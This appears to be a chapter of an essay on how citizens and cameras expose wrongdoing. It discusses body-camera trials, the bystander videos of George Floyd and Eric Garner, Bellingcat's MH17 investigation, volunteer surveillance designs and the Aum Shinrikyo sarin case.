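Early results from police body cameras were encouraging. In 2012 and 2013, researchers in Rialto, a small city in California, randomly chose the shifts on which officers would wear cameras. Officers used force about twice as often on the shifts without cameras. However, only 54 officers took part, and each worked both with and without a camera.

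Washington, DC, then ran a much larger trial, which David Yokum, Anita Ravishankar and Alexander Coppock describe in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (2019). They randomly assigned 1,189 officers to wear cameras and 1,035 to work without them, then compared the two groups on use of force, complaints against officers, arrests and court outcomes. They detected no difference on any of these measures. With 2,224 officers, the trial would probably have detected an effect as large as Rialto's.

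Cameras may still be useful despite this result. Officers without cameras often worked next to officers who had them and may have behaved better as a result, which would hide part of the effect. The Washington police had also gone through years of reform before the trial, so there was less misconduct to prevent than in a worse department. A recording can also help a court after an incident, even if it does not change what the officer does.

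Later reviews point to a modest benefit at most. Cynthia Lum and colleagues, in *Body-worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (2020), combined 30 studies and found no consistent effect on the use of force. Complaints fell by about 17 per cent, but it is unclear whether officers behaved better or people complained less when they knew a recording existed. They also found some evidence that cameras reduce force more when officers have less freedom to switch them off. Morgan Williams and colleagues, in *Body-Worn Cameras in Policing: Benefits and Costs* (2021), added newer trials and estimated that force falls by nearly 10 per cent. They put the benefits to society at about five times the cost, though that figure depends heavily on an uncertain effect.

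Access to the recordings probably matters as much as who wears the cameras. During the Washington trial, the police department held the footage and decided most requests to see it. In 2020 the city began requiring the mayor to publish recordings within days after officers kill someone or use serious force. No trial has measured whether publishing recordings in this way changes how officers behave.

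### Bystanders with phones

The police do not control what a bystander records on a phone. On 25 May 2020 Darnella Frazier, who was 17, filmed the Minneapolis police officer Derek Chauvin kneeling on George Floyd's neck for about nine minutes. The department first said that Floyd had died after a "medical incident" and did not mention the kneeling. Frazier posted her video that night, and the department dismissed four officers the next day. The state's attorney general took over the prosecution, and in April 2021 a jury convicted Chauvin of murder.

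The video exposed a false account of Floyd's death and helped to punish his killer, but neither the camera nor the witnesses saved him. People on the pavement saw that he was dying and told the officers. An off-duty firefighter offered to help, and two witnesses called the emergency number to report the police. The officers were also wearing body cameras. Schneier's objection to the transparent society applies here, because everyone could see what was happening but only the officers had the power to stop it.

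Six years earlier, another clear video led to a very different result. In July 2014 Ramsey Orta filmed a New York police officer, Daniel Pantaleo, with his arm around the neck of Eric Garner, who said repeatedly that he could not breathe. The city's medical examiner ruled the death a homicide. But a grand jury declined to charge Pantaleo, and the department did not dismiss him until 2019. The cases differed mainly in what prosecutors and jurors did with the evidence, although the protests after Floyd's death also put far more pressure on the authorities.

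Famous videos are a poor guide to how often filming restrains the police, because nobody counts the officers who behave better when filmed or the recordings that lead to nothing. The two cases show that a bystander's video can disprove an official lie, and that this is sometimes enough to bring an officer to justice.

### Tracing a missile launcher

Some citizens have developed skills that most camera volunteers lacked. Researchers such as Dekker and Meijer count open-source intelligence as one kind of police work that people now do online. It involves analyzing publicly available information, and its best-known practitioners are the investigators of Bellingcat. The British blogger Eliot Higgins launched Bellingcat with about £50,000 from crowdfunding in July 2014, days before a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine.

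The separatists' online boast about shooting down a plane suggested who had fired the missile, but not where it had come from. Bellingcat's volunteers collected photographs and videos of a Buk missile launcher on a red trailer, all taken by local people that day. They traced the launcher's route by matching buildings, signs and trees in the pictures with satellite images, and by estimating the time of each picture from shadows and from when people had posted about the convoy.

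They then searched for earlier pictures and found a Russian military convoy that people had filmed in June as it travelled from Kursk towards the Ukrainian border. One launcher in it had the same dents, worn markings and damaged side panel. In November 2014 Bellingcat published its conclusion that the launcher belonged to Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade.

An official investigation by police and prosecutors from five countries, who had access to wreckage, witnesses and intercepted telephone calls, reached the same conclusion about the brigade in 2018. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted two Russians and a Ukrainian in their absence of murder and acquitted a third Russian. Russia denied responsibility and did not hand anyone over. The investigators' evidence had satisfied a court, but they could not make a powerful state punish its own people.

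Conditions were unusually good for the investigators. A missile launcher is large and distinctive, and this one travelled in daylight through towns where people had phones. The convoy passed drivers with dashboard cameras, and some Russian soldiers posted pictures of themselves online. The investigators could spend months on a single detail. They also published the images and their reasoning for each match, so hostile readers could look for mistakes.

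These conditions do not last once a government notices them. In 2019 Russia banned soldiers from carrying smartphones on duty and from posting about their service. A state preparing a secret weapon would enforce such rules from the start.

Open-source investigators can also uncover information too dangerous to publish. In 2021 Bellingcat found that American soldiers had been using public flashcard apps to memorise security procedures for nuclear weapons in Europe. The cards showed which vaults held weapons and where the cameras were. Bellingcat contacted the military, and the cards disappeared from the apps before the article came out. A less careful group could have passed these details to a thief.

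### Why some watchers succeeded

Citizens can recognize a violation only if it looks different from ordinary life. An officer kneeling on a man's neck for nine minutes is unmistakable, but a man with a bag doesn't stand out at a marathon because hundreds of other people look like him. Border crossings should have been easy to spot, since the cameras pointed at places where few people had reason to be, but poor pictures made them hard to see.

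Schneier describes US HomeGuard, a design meant to address this problem. The entrepreneur Jay Walker proposed it in 2003. It would have covered only places where nobody should ever be, such as the strip between two fences at a nuclear plant. Paid volunteers would have looked at still photographs and answered one question: "Is there a person or a vehicle in this picture?" Several people would have seen each photograph, and professional guards would have dealt with anything they found. Walker never won government support, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

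Having several people check each photograph would reduce errors. Suppose each watcher wrongly sees a person in 1 per cent of empty photographs and misses 10 per cent of intruders. If three people check every photograph and an alarm requires at least two of them to report an intruder, false alarms fall to about 0.03 per cent and missed intruders to about 3 per cent. This works only if the watchers judge independently, and Reddit's users did not.

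HomeGuard would also have slipped in photographs with known answers to check whether people were paying attention. This would have helped because people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. People who rarely find anything give up too soon, and someone watching for a catastrophic weapon might never see a real one.

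Training and local knowledge both help people recognise a violation. The man in Watertown was not a detective, but he could tell something was wrong because he knew how he had left his boat. Time lets people check what they find. Bellingcat could discard a bad match before publishing, and Safecast's drivers could measure a doubtful street again. The Texas deputies had to decide within minutes whether to act on reports that were usually wrong. Reddit's users had time to check but published their guesses anyway.

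Even a correct finding needs someone independent to act on it. The video of Floyd's death reached a prosecutor outside the police department, and the evidence about Flight 17 reached courts outside Russia. A resident who sees an abuse through Sharp Eyes can report it only to the government responsible. Independence matters most when citizens are trying to restrain officials, because they can usually rely on the ordinary police to catch a smuggler or a thief.

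### From smugglers to weapons of mass destruction

Nearly all of this evidence concerns common crimes. Results would probably be worse for rare crimes, because false positives would outnumber real cases even more than they did in Texas. Bostrom's system would have the same problem, but its officers would at least see the same kind of evidence each time.

Mistakes also do more harm when people are frightened. After the Boston Marathon bombing, a wrong guess led to abuse within hours. If the suspected weapon were a pathogen, neighbours or police might attack an innocent biologist before anyone could test a sample. But waiting for certainty could be even worse, because the attack might come first. Bellingcat took almost four months to link the launcher that shot down Flight MH17 to a Russian brigade, and it began investigating only after 298 people had died.

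In June 1994, the cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked Matsumoto with sarin. Yoshiyuki Kono, a local resident, called for help after the gas poisoned his wife, who never recovered. Kono was innocent, but because he kept chemicals at home, the police treated him as a suspect, newspapers presented him as the likely culprit, and strangers sent him threats.

Meanwhile, in July, villagers living near the cult's compound at the foot of Mount Fuji complained to the police about a foul smell. It came from the factory where the cult was making its chemical weapons, though the villagers could not have known that. Police later found sarin residue in soil from the area, and a national newspaper reported the finding on 1 January 1995. The police were still preparing to raid the cult when it attacked the Tokyo subway on 20 March.

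The villagers therefore detected the danger eight months before the attack. The authorities failed to decide and act in time, partly because the police were wary of moving against a registered religion and partly because different local forces held different pieces of the evidence. A chemist with the authority to test the air promptly and a duty to tell every police force the result might have solved these problems, whereas more volunteers around the compound would not have.

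The case is encouraging for one kind of citizen monitoring, because sarin production on that scale, unlike a virus in a sealed flask, was hard to hide from the neighbours. But one case does not show how often neighbours notice such a factory, since nobody can count the complaints that police rightly dismissed.

Governments could learn more by staging harmless violations. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office set up a fake company, with little more than a post office box, and obtained a federal licence to buy radioactive material. Its investigators then altered the licence and arranged to buy enough material for a dirty bomb. Because they had planned the deception, they knew exactly what the inspectors had missed. Governments could test a network of volunteers the same way, with a harmless radioactive source in a backpack or a suspicious but useless order of DNA. Repeated tests would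 give the volunteers some practice and show how many violations they missed, which none of the public camera schemes could do.
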